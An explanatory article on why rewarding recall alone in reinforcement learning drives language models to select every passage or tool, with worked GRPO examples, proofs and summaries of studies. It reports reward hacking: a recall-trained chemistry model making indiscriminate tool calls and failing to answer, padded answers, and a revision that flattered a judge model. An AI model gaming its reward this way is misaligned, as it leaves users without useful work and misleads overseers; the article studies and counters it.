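# Why rewarding recall alone teaches a model to select everything, and how precision terms prevent it

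## Selecting items from a pool, and how the selection is scored

In a selection task, a model picks some items from a larger collection. Search engines do this with documents, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do it with passages, software tools and facts. Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search systems, describe how good a selection is. Recall is the share of the wanted items that the model picked, and precision is the share of the picked items that were wanted. To train a model on such a task, developers have to turn these measures into a reward, a number that training pushes up. If the reward is recall alone, a model can reach the maximum by picking everything.

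### Three selection tasks

To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the relevant passages. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, trained models to do this on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each split into 64 passages. The model lists the numbers of the passages it selects as useful, then answers the question. One training document is *The Last American*, a story by J. A. Mitchell about a vanished people called the Mehrikans. The question is why they disappeared even though they had beaten a European fleet. The answer depends on four passages. One describes the battle, another describes the greed that started the war, and the other two describe the violent climate and the nervous diseases that emptied the country.

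A similar problem is choosing tools, which are functions that the model can call, such as a database lookup or a calculator. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions using a collection of 137 tools, 55 of which serve those questions. Each question needs two to six calls, 3.15 on average. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out that some public collections hold well over ten thousand tools, so the descriptions cannot all fit into the text that a model reads at once. Their system splits the user's request into steps, a search program fetches at most 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

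The third task is deciding which points to include in a written answer. The model can write almost anything instead of choosing from a numbered list, but a grader can still check the answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain. Dariani and colleagues tried a simple reward of this kind, based on what fraction of the values the tools should have returned (such as a molecular weight) appear in the model's final answer.

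### Pool, gold set and policy

The candidate pool is the set of items from which the model may select. The gold set, G, contains the items that someone has labelled as the ones the model should select. The name comes from information retrieval, where the "gold standard" is a judgement of whether each document is relevant to each query. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, stresses that a document is relevant if it meets the need behind the query, not just because it contains the query's words. The chapter also notes that a yes-or-no judgement is a simplification, because some documents are more relevant than others.

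Gold sets contain mistakes, so their source matters. Chen and colleagues had a large language model write questions about clusters of related passages and name the passages that each question depends on. The same model graded the results, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues started from ToolBench, a public dataset that takes its gold tools from one recorded solution to each request. They found that some of these tools matched nothing the user had written and that others were near-duplicates, so they filtered them out before training. Without the filter, a model would have lost marks for correctly leaving out an unnecessary tool.

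A selection policy is the model's rule for choosing a subset Z of the pool, given the input. The rule may be random, because a language model given the same question twice can select different passages. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the policy as a probability distribution over all possible subsets, given the document and the question.

In the formulas for the two measures, vertical bars denote the number of items in a set, and Z ∩ G is the set of items that are both selected and gold.

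recall = |Z ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |Z ∩ G| / |Z|

The numerators are the same. Recall divides by the size of the gold set, which is fixed before the model does anything, while precision divides by the size of the selection, which is up to the model. Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, describe recall as a measure of completeness and precision as a measure of purity. (If the model selects nothing, precision is zero divided by zero, and the designer has to decide what that should count as.)

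Accuracy, the share of all items that the model sorts correctly into wanted and unwanted, works badly as a measure when wanted items are rare. If 4 passages out of 50 are gold, a model that selects nothing is right about the other 46 and has an accuracy of 92%. The imbalance is worse in document search, where normally over 99.9% of documents are irrelevant, according to *Evaluation in information retrieval*.

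### Fifty passages, four of them gold

Suppose a document has 50 passages, 4 of which are gold. Four policies show most of the ways selection can go right or wrong. "Everything" selects all 50 passages. "Careful" selects 5, of which 3 are gold. "One safe pick" selects one gold passage and nothing else. "Exact" selects the 4 gold passages and no others.

| Policy | Passages selected | Gold passages among them | Recall | Precision |
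| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Careful | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| One safe pick | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Exact | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 0.08 is 4 divided by 50, the proportion of gold items in the whole pool. This proportion is the base rate, which Buckland and Gey call "generality". It is also the precision that a random selection would have on average. The Everything policy does no better on precision than a policy that picks passages at random, since neither uses the question.

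Policies like Everything appear in research, usually for comparison. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a paper on choosing tools for genomics questions, includes an "All-Tools" baseline that calls the full library every time.

Recall alone scores Everything and Exact at 1 and Careful at 0.75, even though Careful is more useful than Everything to someone who has to use the selections. Careful misses one relevant passage but cuts the reading from 50 passages to 5, whereas Everything returns the whole document. Precision alone scores One safe pick as highly as Exact, although One safe pick misses three quarters of the evidence. Only Exact gets the top score on both measures in the table, which is the reason for combining them in a single number such as the F-beta score.

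### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of worked answers. The model produces an output, a program or another model assigns that output a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. The designer's goals affect this process only through the reward. If two outputs get the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for favouring either, however different they look to a person.

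Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a popular version of this, and Chen and colleagues, Dariani and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues all use it. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to do mathematics. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Chen and colleagues used 8, and Dariani and colleagues 5.
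2. The reward function gives each output a reward, r.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each r.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. The outcome is the output's advantage: (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. It changes the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

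An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves much of the memory. The version in *DeepSeekMath* also includes a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose that, in the 50-passage example, the reward is recall and a group contains four outputs, one with each of the selections in the table. The rewards are 1 for Everything, 0.75 for Careful, 0.25 for One safe pick and 1 for Exact. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.31, so the advantages are about +0.82 for Everything, 0 for Careful, −1.63 for One safe pick and +0.82 for Exact. Training therefore reinforces selecting all 50 passages as strongly as it reinforces Exact. It doesn't reinforce Careful, because Careful's reward equals the group's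 mean.

An output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group. The same Careful selection would have a positive advantage in a group of worse ones. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the size of GRPO's update scales with the group's standard deviation. A group split evenly between right and wrong therefore gives the largest update, and a unanimous group gives none. This means that once a model has settled on selecting everything, it gets a recall reward of 1 every time, and the recall reward can no longer change its behavior.

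Some variants of GRPO leave out the division in step 4. This changes the size of the advantages but not their signs or order, so Everything would still tie with Exact.

### Why designers reward selection at all

A designer could avoid scoring selections by rewarding only the final answer. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two well-known methods for training models to search, do roughly that. But a single score for the answer often gives little information about which of the selected items helped.

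Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, give the example of a model that makes three perfect searches, then combines the results wrongly and gets a reward of zero. If other outputs in the group scored higher, training makes the good searches less likely along with the bad reasoning. Something similar can happen to Careful, whose selection lacks one gold passage. If that passage was essential, the answer will probably be wrong and earn zero, the same reward as an output that picked five useless passages.

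On hard questions, the model may get no signal. With right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick calculate the chance that a group is unanimous as p^n + (1 − p)^n, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly and n is the number of outputs. For a question the model gets right 5% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous about two times in three, nearly always because all eight answers are wrong. The eight outputs may have selected very different passages, some much better than others, but the model gets no signal from these differences.

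When Chen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for only the answer, the share of gold passages it listed soon stopped rising, and so did the accuracy of its answers. They also prove that the signal for selecting any one gold passage becomes tiny when the model rarely selects the others that the answer depends on. When they added a reward for the selection, both recall and accuracy kept improving. Their largest model scored 46.5 with this added reward on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents, compared with 39.8 with the answer-only reward. The selection reward included precision as well as recall, so these results are evidence for rewarding selection in general, not for rewarding recall alone.

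Other designers have used similar rewards. *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026), on finding the right pages in visual documents, adds a reward for the choice of pages on the grounds that the correctness of the answer does not directly supervise that choice. *MemRetriever* (2026), on searching a long-term memory, rewards each search step by how much it adds to the gold evidence found so far. Goel and colleagues use the simplest reward, the average of a 1 or 0 for the final answer and the recall of the documents retrieved. A model that finds every needed document but answers wrongly therefore gets 0.5 instead of zero. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, their model answered 31.7% correctly before they added any synthetic training questions, compared with 25.4% for Search-R1, and its recall was 60.5% compared with 53.8%. They had also changed other parts of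 the training procedure, so only some of the improvement can be attributed to the recall term.

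## Why a reward for coverage alone is maximised by selecting everything

A coverage reward, such as recall, rises when the model selects a gold item and never falls when it adds another item. Selecting the whole pool therefore maximises any coverage reward.

### Adding an item never lowers recall

When the model selects another item, the numerator of recall goes up by one if the item is gold and stays the same if it isn't. The denominator is fixed. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe recall as a non-decreasing function of the number of documents retrieved. Recall reaches 1 once the selection contains the whole gold set, and stays at 1 whatever else the model adds.

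In the example with 50 passages, 4 of them gold, each of the other 46 can be selected or left out without changing recall. So 2^46 selections, or about 70 trillion, have a recall of 1. They include Exact and Everything, and contain 27 passages on average.

Buckland and Gey consider a collection of 1,000 documents, 100 of them relevant. A perfect search finds the relevant ones first, so after 100 documents its recall and precision are both 1. If it continues through the other 900, recall stays at 1 while precision falls to 0.1. They note that retrieving the entire database always gives full recall but "defeats the purpose of a retrieval system".

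### An unsure model does best by selecting everything

A model can only choose Exact if it knows which items are gold. Everything earns the same reward without the model reading the question. A policy like this, which earns a high reward without using the input, is called degenerate.

Selecting only the gold passages gives the same recall as selecting everything, but if the model is unsure which passages are gold, selecting everything maximises expected recall. Suppose the model knows that four passages are gold and gives passage i a probability q_i of being one of them. The expected recall of a selection is the sum of q_i over the selected passages, divided by 4. No term is negative, so leaving a passage out can never raise expected recall. Even a passage with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being gold adds 0.00025.

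Suppose the model picks the four likeliest passages and each has a 90% chance of being gold. On average these picks include 3.6 of the four gold passages, so expected recall is 0.9. The other 0.4 is among the 46 passages it left out, so adding all 46 raises expected recall to 1. A recall reward therefore favors adding them, though most people would think 46 more passages far too many for an average gain of 0.4 gold passages.

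Selecting everything earns 1 for every possible gold set, so the conclusion holds whatever the numbers are, and whether or not the model knows how many passages are gold. Any smaller selection earns less than 1 when the gold set contains an item it left out. In decision-theoretic terms, selecting everything weakly dominates the alternatives, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. A model with better judgement loses less reward by being selective, but selectivity never increases its reward.

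### How training drifts toward larger selections

Training doesn't always find the best policy, so it also matters which way each update pushes. In a simple model of selection, the policy includes each item independently, with probability

p_i = sigmoid(s_i + b)

Here sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The score s_i applies only to item i, while b is shared by all items, so raising b makes every item more likely to be selected. A language model that writes a list of passage numbers has no single parameter like b, but its overall tendency to add another number instead of ending the list has the same effect.

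Expected recall is the sum of p_i over the gold items, divided by |G|. Training moves each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the expected reward rises as the parameter rises. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which gives these gradients:

| Parameter | Gradient of expected recall |
| --- | --- |
| s_i, gold item | p_i(1 − p_i) / \|G\| |
| s_i, irrelevant item | 0 |
| b | sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over the gold items, divided by \|G\| |

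The gradient for b is always positive, so training raises b along with the scores of gold items. The scores of irrelevant items don't change, but the higher b makes those items more likely to be selected too. No gradient is ever negative, so training never makes any item less likely to be selected.

Suppose the model starts by including each of the 50 passages with probability 0.1, so it selects 5 on average. The gradient is 0.0225 for the score of each gold passage and 0.09 for b, so b rises four times as fast. Suppose training continues on this one question with the same step size for every parameter. By the time the model selects each gold passage 95% of the time, it selects each irrelevant one 87% of the time. It then selects about 44 passages on average, with a precision of about 0.09, barely above the base rate of 0.08.

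A real network can do better than this because it can learn what relevant passages look like and apply that to new questions. The gradient for b also shrinks as the model becomes certain of the gold passages. If it selects each of them 99.9% of the time, the gradient is about 0.001, ninety times smaller than at the start. A model that already spots relevant passages well may therefore not drift far towards selecting everything.

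More generally, the gradient for b equals the covariance between the reward and the number of items selected. This follows from an identity that Chen and colleagues use in their proofs. The covariance is positive when longer selections tend to receive higher rewards. It is never negative for any coverage reward if picks are independent, but it can be if they depend on one another. For example, a model might list many passages when it hasn't found the right ones and only a few when it has. Longer lists would then receive lower rewards on average, and training on recall would shorten them.

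Early in training this is unlikely to help, because a model that can't yet tell which passages are relevant raises its recall mainly by listing more passages. A random 5 passages miss all four gold ones 65% of the time, while a random 20 miss all four 12% of the time.

GRPO estimates the same covariance from the outputs in a group. The estimate is the sum of each output's advantage times the difference between its selection size and the group's mean size. In the earlier group, Everything, Careful, One safe pick and Exact have sizes of 50, 5, 1 and 4, with a mean of 15. Everything contributes about +29, One safe pick about +23, Exact about −9 and Careful 0. The total is positive, so this group pushes the model toward longer lists even though one of its outputs is Exact.

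GRPO also turns small gains in recall into large advantages. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on which output scored higher, not on the size of the gap. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect in larger groups. If seven outputs have a recall of 0.75 and an eighth selects everything, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the seven had a recall of 0.99.

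Longer lists earn higher rewards until every output in a group contains the whole gold set. After that, every output earns the same reward, so a list of 4 passages scores no better than a list of 50.

Adding a reward for the final answer may not change much. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that when a reward has several components, GRPO's advantages correlate more strongly with the components that vary more. When correct answers are rare, recall is likely to vary more than the answer reward, and in a group where every answer is wrong, which outputs training reinforces depends only on recall. Dariani and colleagues found that a chemistry model trained on recall alone learned to call tools indiscriminately.

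### LongRLVR's two propositions

The case for a coverage reward is that the final answer gives too little guidance on what to select. Chen and colleagues make this precise in two propositions. They assume that the expected answer reward for a selection Z is μ + f(Z ∩ G), where μ is a baseline and f never falls when the selection gains a gold passage. Proposition 1 says that if answers are the only thing rewarded, the gradient for the score of gold passage j lies between zero and

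p_j(1 − p_j) × δ_j × Pr(E_j)

Here p_j is the probability that the model selects the passage, and δ_j is an upper limit on what the passage can add to the answer reward. E_j is the event that the selection already contains the other evidence that makes the passage useful.

The last factor makes the gradient very small when a question needs several passages. Suppose a question can be answered only with all four gold passages, and the model selects each one independently with probability 0.1. For any one passage, the other three are all selected one time in 1,000. If a correct answer is worth 1, the gradient is 0.09 × 0.001, or 0.00009. Training therefore almost never rewards the model for selecting a useful passage, because at least one of the others is almost always missing.

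Chen and colleagues state this bound for dependent selections too, but their proof works only for independent ones. Its last step uses the unconditional probability of E_j in place of the probability of E_j given that the model selected passage j. Consider a model that selects all four gold passages 10% of the time and none of them otherwise. Its gradient is 0.09, ten times the bound of 0.009. So the gradient vanishes for a model that selects passages independently, but it can remain for a model that already tends to select related passages together.

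Proposition 2 adds a reward of α_k for each gold passage k in the selection. If every α_k is 1/|G|, this reward is recall. The gradient for the score of gold passage j becomes

answer gradient + α_j p_j(1 − p_j) + sum of α_k Cov(z_k, z_j) over the other gold passages k

where z_k is 1 if the model selects passage k and 0 if it doesn't. The middle term doesn't depend on E_j, so the model gets credit for a gold passage whether or not it found the others. In the example with four passages, this term is 0.0225, which is 250 times the gradient from the answer alone. (It is still close to zero for a passage that the model almost never selects, since p_j is then close to zero.) For GRPO, Chen and colleagues derive the same gradient multiplied by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of outputs in the group. For their groups of eight that is 7/8, so very little changes.

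This additive reward has the flaw described above, because Everything always gets the maximum, which is the sum of all the α_k. The answer reward doesn't correct the flaw under the paper's assumption that f depends only on which gold passages are present. Irrelevant passages then don't affect the answer reward, so the total of the two rewards is also a coverage reward. In practice, a lot of irrelevant text can make a question harder to answer, which would give the model some reason to be selective.

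The covariance terms can make the problem worse by raising the scores of irrelevant passages. Chen and colleagues present these terms as a benefit because they strengthen the signal for the gold passages when the model tends to select related passages together. But the gradient of the additive reward for an irrelevant passage consists of the same kind of terms. If the model tends to select that passage along with the gold ones, perhaps because it covers the same subject, training raises its score too. A model whose lists vary in length can create such correlations among all the passages.

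Chen and colleagues write that recall would "incentivize a degenerate policy of selecting all available chunks", and in their experiments they use the F-beta score, which includes precision. Their appendix doesn't extend Proposition 2 to F-beta. The proof splits the reward into a separate term for each gold passage, which can't be done with F-beta because precision depends on the whole selection.

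A weaker result holds for F-beta if the picks are independent. Adding a gold passage raises recall and never lowers precision, so it always raises F-beta, and the gradient for the passage's score is positive. But the gradient no longer includes the guaranteed term α_j p_j(1 − p_j), and its size depends on what else the model has selected. The paper's theory therefore supports giving credit for individual passages, but it covers a different reward from the one used to produce the results.

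### If the correct set is also optimal, is the reward wrong?

A defender of recall could argue that Exact also gets the maximum reward, so a good enough model would gain nothing by selecting the whole pool.

A model rewarded for coverage alone would also have no reason to avoid selecting everything. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies the case where several outputs share the maximum reward. Infinitely many policies are then optimal, because any mixture of those outputs is equally good.

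A KL penalty, which penalizes drifting from the starting model, breaks the tie in favor of the top-scoring outputs that the starting model already favored. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's weight approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the starting model restricted to the top-scoring outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the starting model includes each of the 50 passages with probability 0.1, the filtered model always includes the four gold passages, adds 4.6 irrelevant ones on average, and produces Exact less than 1% of the time.

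That is still far better than Everything, but a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, which never misses a gold passage. Dymetman argues that in this case a small penalty favors whichever policy produces top-scoring outputs most often, even if it is far from the filtered model. In a toy example with five possible outputs, a policy that is right 98% of the time but badly skewed toward one output beats a policy that is right 93% of the time and much closer to the filtered model. In a selection task with a recall reward, Everything is the one policy that produces a top-scoring output every time without recognizing a single gold passage. A heavier penalty would discourage the model from selecting everything, but would also hinder it from learning to find the gold passages. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty entirely.

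So the defender is right about a model that always knows the gold set. For any other model, Everything has the higher expected recall.

### When recall alone is acceptable

If the model has to return a fixed number of items, it can't select everything, and adding one item means dropping another. With k picks, precision equals recall multiplied by |G|/k, so for a given question, raising one raises the other. Because the number of items never varies, its covariance with the reward is zero, and training no longer pushes the model toward longer selections. The tool-selection system described earlier works this way, since the model picks one tool for each step. An upper limit is weaker than a fixed number, because a recall reward still encourages the model to select as many items as the limit allows.

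Someone then has to choose how many items to retrieve. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, raising the number from 5 to 30 lifted recall from 73.62% to 90.82%, but it also increased the text that the model had to read from 2,197 to 11,137 tokens on average. The last step, from 20 to 30 items, added 2.66 points of recall and about 44% more text. The researchers settled on 20. Training a model on recall alone would have pushed it past 20, because recall was still rising.

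Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each selected item can also keep the selection small, if the penalty is large enough. The time a user spends reading extra passages affects training only if the reward accounts for it. With four gold passages and a penalty of 0.01 per passage, including any passage with more than a 4% chance of being gold raises the expected reward. A model with no information about which of the 50 passages are gold gives each one an 8% chance, so it would still select them all.

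Selecting everything does little harm when most passages are gold. Its precision is the base rate, so if 45 of 50 passages are gold, its precision is 0.9 and a perfect selection would save the reader only five passages. But the base rate can differ a lot between questions, so a pool that is mostly relevant on average may contain very little of use for some of them.

Recall is also a reasonable goal for the first stage of a search if a later stage can filter the results with little computation. For very large databases, Buckland and Gey recommend a broad first search with high recall, then a more detailed search within the results. The second search has to use different methods or additional clues, since repeating the first would return the same documents. They show that searching in two stages can improve both recall and precision. But the first stage still has to narrow the pool. If it passes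 everything on, the filter has to process the whole collection, and if the filter is fast enough to do that, the first stage isn't needed. A first stage trained on recall therefore usually needs a fixed output size as well.

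## Reward hacking, and what models trained on recall did

The chemistry study by Dariani and colleagues is the clearest test of whether real models learn to select everything. They trained copies of the same model on the same questions with different rewards, including recall alone.

### A chemistry model that kept calling tools

Dariani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,566 questions and tested it on 200 others. The model had up to 16 turns per question. In each turn it wrote some reasoning and called a tool with particular arguments, such as a compound's name, and a server ran the tool and returned the result. The episode ended when the model wrote an answer or ran out of turns. The gold set for each question was the list of calls in a validated solution, which averaged 3.15 calls.

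The recall reward is the share of these gold calls that the model makes with the right tool and arguments. Extra calls don't lower the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on F1, the F-beta score with beta set to 1, which weights precision and recall equally. The test results below compare only tool names and count surplus repeats as errors.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
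| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 85.09 | 86.17 | 85.62 |
| Trained on recall | 19.70 | 98.25 | 32.82 |
| Trained on F1 | 94.33 | 89.98 | 92.11 |

Training on recall did raise recall, by 12 points. But precision fell by 65 points, because the model now made 18.33 calls per question. About half of them reused a tool it had already called. In 97% of episodes it ran out of turns without writing an answer. (An average above 16 presumably means that some turns contained several calls.)

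All of this fits the reward. Another call never lowers recall, while writing an answer adds no reward and rules out further calls. Reusing a tool can also raise recall, because a gold call counts only if its arguments match, and a second try with different arguments may succeed where the first failed. The model can't literally select everything, since the possible arguments are endless, so using up its turns is the closest it can get. It still has to read the question to get the arguments right, which makes its policy less degenerate than Everything.

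Dariani and colleagues tried three F1 rewards: one for tool names, one for names and arguments (the one in the table), and one that combined tool names with a reward for the final answer. With all three, the average number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the gold average and every episode ended with an answer. Two of the three give no credit for the answer, like the recall reward, so the lack of an answer reward can't by itself explain why the recall-trained model stopped answering. Repeated calls also don't affect the tool-name reward, yet the model trained on it rarely repeated a tool. Penalizing unneeded tools seems to have been enough to prevent the general increase in calls.

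The study covers one benchmark and compares these rewards on a single small model. To see the full effect of any flaw in the reward, the researchers also skipped their usual warm-up, in which the model first learns to imitate worked solutions. A warmed-up model might have drifted more slowly. The experiment shows that a recall reward can ruin a model that was already fairly good at the task, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training runs.

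### Long answers and long lists in other experiments

Models that write answers can also learn to include too much. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching, with a second language model simulating the search engine. In early experiments they rewarded an "exact match" with the gold answer. The model often responded with very long answers, which were more likely to contain the gold answer.

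This shouldn't work under the usual definition of exact match. Sun and colleagues test their finished models by requiring the answer to equal a gold answer, apart from minor differences in form, so a long answer fails. Their training reward was presumably looser and accepted any answer containing the gold text, though they don't say so. That would make it a coverage reward with a single gold item, because adding words would never lower it.

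Sun and colleagues replaced it with an F1 score that counts words:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the gold answer)

If the gold answer is "Beijing", the answer "Beijing" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. A list of ten one-word city names that includes Beijing scores 2 × 1 / (10 + 1), or about 0.18. A reward that only checks whether the answer contains the gold text would give both answers 1.

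A strict exact match can leave even less room for padding than F1. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), a model trained on F1 wrote answers about 18% longer on average than one trained on exact match, and scored lower on both measures. This makes it more likely that the early ZeroSearch experiments used a loose reward. However, strict matching only suits questions with short, standard answers, and it gives no credit for a nearly correct selection.

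Other researchers have seen similar behavior in different tasks. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that listed a large number of emotion words, since each extra word raised its chance of matching a gold one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques was rewarded for covering the points in human critiques. It produced far too many, and its benchmark results fell while its training reward rose. *MaskSearch* (2025) reports padded answers under a recall reward, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision term to counter verbosity in models trained on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. These reports are all consistent with the chemistry study, but most are brief and lack its side-by-side comparison.

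### What makes a reward hackable

In all these cases the model was raising a proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that makes the result worse by the designer's real aim. The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares the proxy with the true reward, a score that would capture the designer's aim perfectly. The two are hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

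J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected reward. In other words, a switch from π to π′ looks like an improvement on the proxy but is really a loss.

Their main example is itself a selection task. A robot chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns the sum of the rooms' values. The designer may simplify those values, and only some simplifications are safe:

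| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen alone |

Roughly, a designer can omit details if all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that is included.

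This rule also applies to recall. In the example with 50 passages, 4 of them gold, suppose that each gold passage adds 1 to a selection's true value for the reader and each irrelevant one takes away c by wasting time. Recall ignores this loss. In the worst case, one selection has one more gold passage than another but also has all 46 irrelevant passages, while the other has none. The difference in true value is then 1 − 46c. If c is at most 1/46, or about 0.02, recall never ranks two selections the wrong way round. If c is larger, recall is hackable, because the selection with higher recall can have lower true value.

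That result depends on the policy always making the same selection. If the policy can be random, recall is hackable however small the penalty c for each irrelevant passage is. Suppose c is 0.001. One policy always selects only three gold passages. Another selects the same three and all 46 irrelevant passages, and adds the fourth gold passage 1% of the time. The second policy has higher expected recall (0.7525 instead of 0.75) but lower expected true value (2.964 instead of 3).

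Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies close to the optimum or to nearly deterministic ones.

A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it produces each output or, in longer tasks, how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise in exactly the same direction, some change in these frequencies would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Such a change is possible if the set of policies leaves room for a small step in every direction.

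A real network has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, so it can't adjust its output probabilities in every direction, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets of policies without this freedom allow a useful unhackable proxy.

Their second theorem is more encouraging, stating that for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem also requires that the policies not all lie on a single line in the space of outcome frequencies. The simplest exception is a set of two policies. Any proxy that isn't constant ranks one above the other, so it either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it. The later paper calls the gap a minor oversight, since the exception is easy to rule out.

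Limiting what a policy can do may work as well as improving the reward. *T-Search* (2026), which trained a model for multi-step search, kept recall as its main reward, but the surrounding software limits how many passages the model can return, so it can't return everything. In early trials, precision and F1 rewards had made the model too cautious, and it searched less and stopped with incomplete evidence.

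Skalse and colleagues also warn that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs that would never come up in training.

### Comparing the trained model with its starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard of Skalse and colleagues too strict, because almost no realistic proxy can meet it. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for some ordinary range of behavior. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, which represents that behavior, and has two parts:

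1. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy.
2. A policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's journey time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. But when they trained a policy to maximize average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the cars on the ramps stayed stuck there. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

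The recall-trained chemistry model meets the second part of the definition. Users want correct answers, and the untrained model gave them on 54% of the questions. The recall-trained model failed to answer 97% of the time, and a missing answer counts as wrong, so it could be right at most 3% of the time. The model trained on F1 got 60% right, which is better than the untrained model, so it was not reward hacking by this standard.

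The first part is harder to check, because Dariani and colleagues don't report how recall correlates with correct answers in the untrained model. But that model's precision and recall imply that it made about 3.2 calls per question, almost exactly the gold average. When the number of calls barely varies, a model can raise recall only by choosing better calls. Recall was therefore probably a good guide to quality at the start, and the correlation broke down as training increased the number of calls.

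Recall might have looked like a bad proxy from the outset if the starting model had been Llama-3.1-8B, another model in the study. Before training, it had a recall of 84.90% and a precision of only 36.70%, which implies about 7.3 calls per question. A designer who looked at its outputs would have noticed the extra calls. Training on F1 raised its precision to 95.31% and its recall to 93.64%.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster for outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Suppose the base policy includes each of the 50 passages with probability 0.1, so that it selects all of them with probability 10^−50. Always selecting everything has a KL divergence of about 115 from the base policy and a chi-squared divergence of about 10^50. For Exact, the figures are about 14 and 1.3 million. Both measures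 penalize Everything far more than Exact, but they also penalize Exact, so the designer still has to find a weight that lets the model improve. In the traffic simulation, the best version of the chi-squared penalty brought the true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as the base policy.

### Flawed formulas, flawed judges and tampering

In the chemistry study, a program correctly calculated the recall reward by comparing the model's calls with the gold list. A more accurate grader wouldn't have helped, because the formula itself gives its highest score to policies that nobody wants.

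The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rewards as compressing behavior, meaning that very different outputs can get the same score. Recall is an extreme case because it scores Exact and Everything the same.

When a language model acts as the judge, its measurements can be wrong even if the reward formula is sound. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system whose instructions were repeatedly revised by an automatic process. One revision raised the share of explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. A more accurate judge would have helped in this case.

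Not every error in a reward leads to hacking. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score but still ranks the outputs correctly. Other errors mostly add noise. Dariani and colleagues added a reward for the final answer that checked whether each value from the tools appeared in it digit for digit. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value, so the reward marked many good answers as wrong. Training with it was less stable than with the other F1 rewards, but they report no new shortcut.

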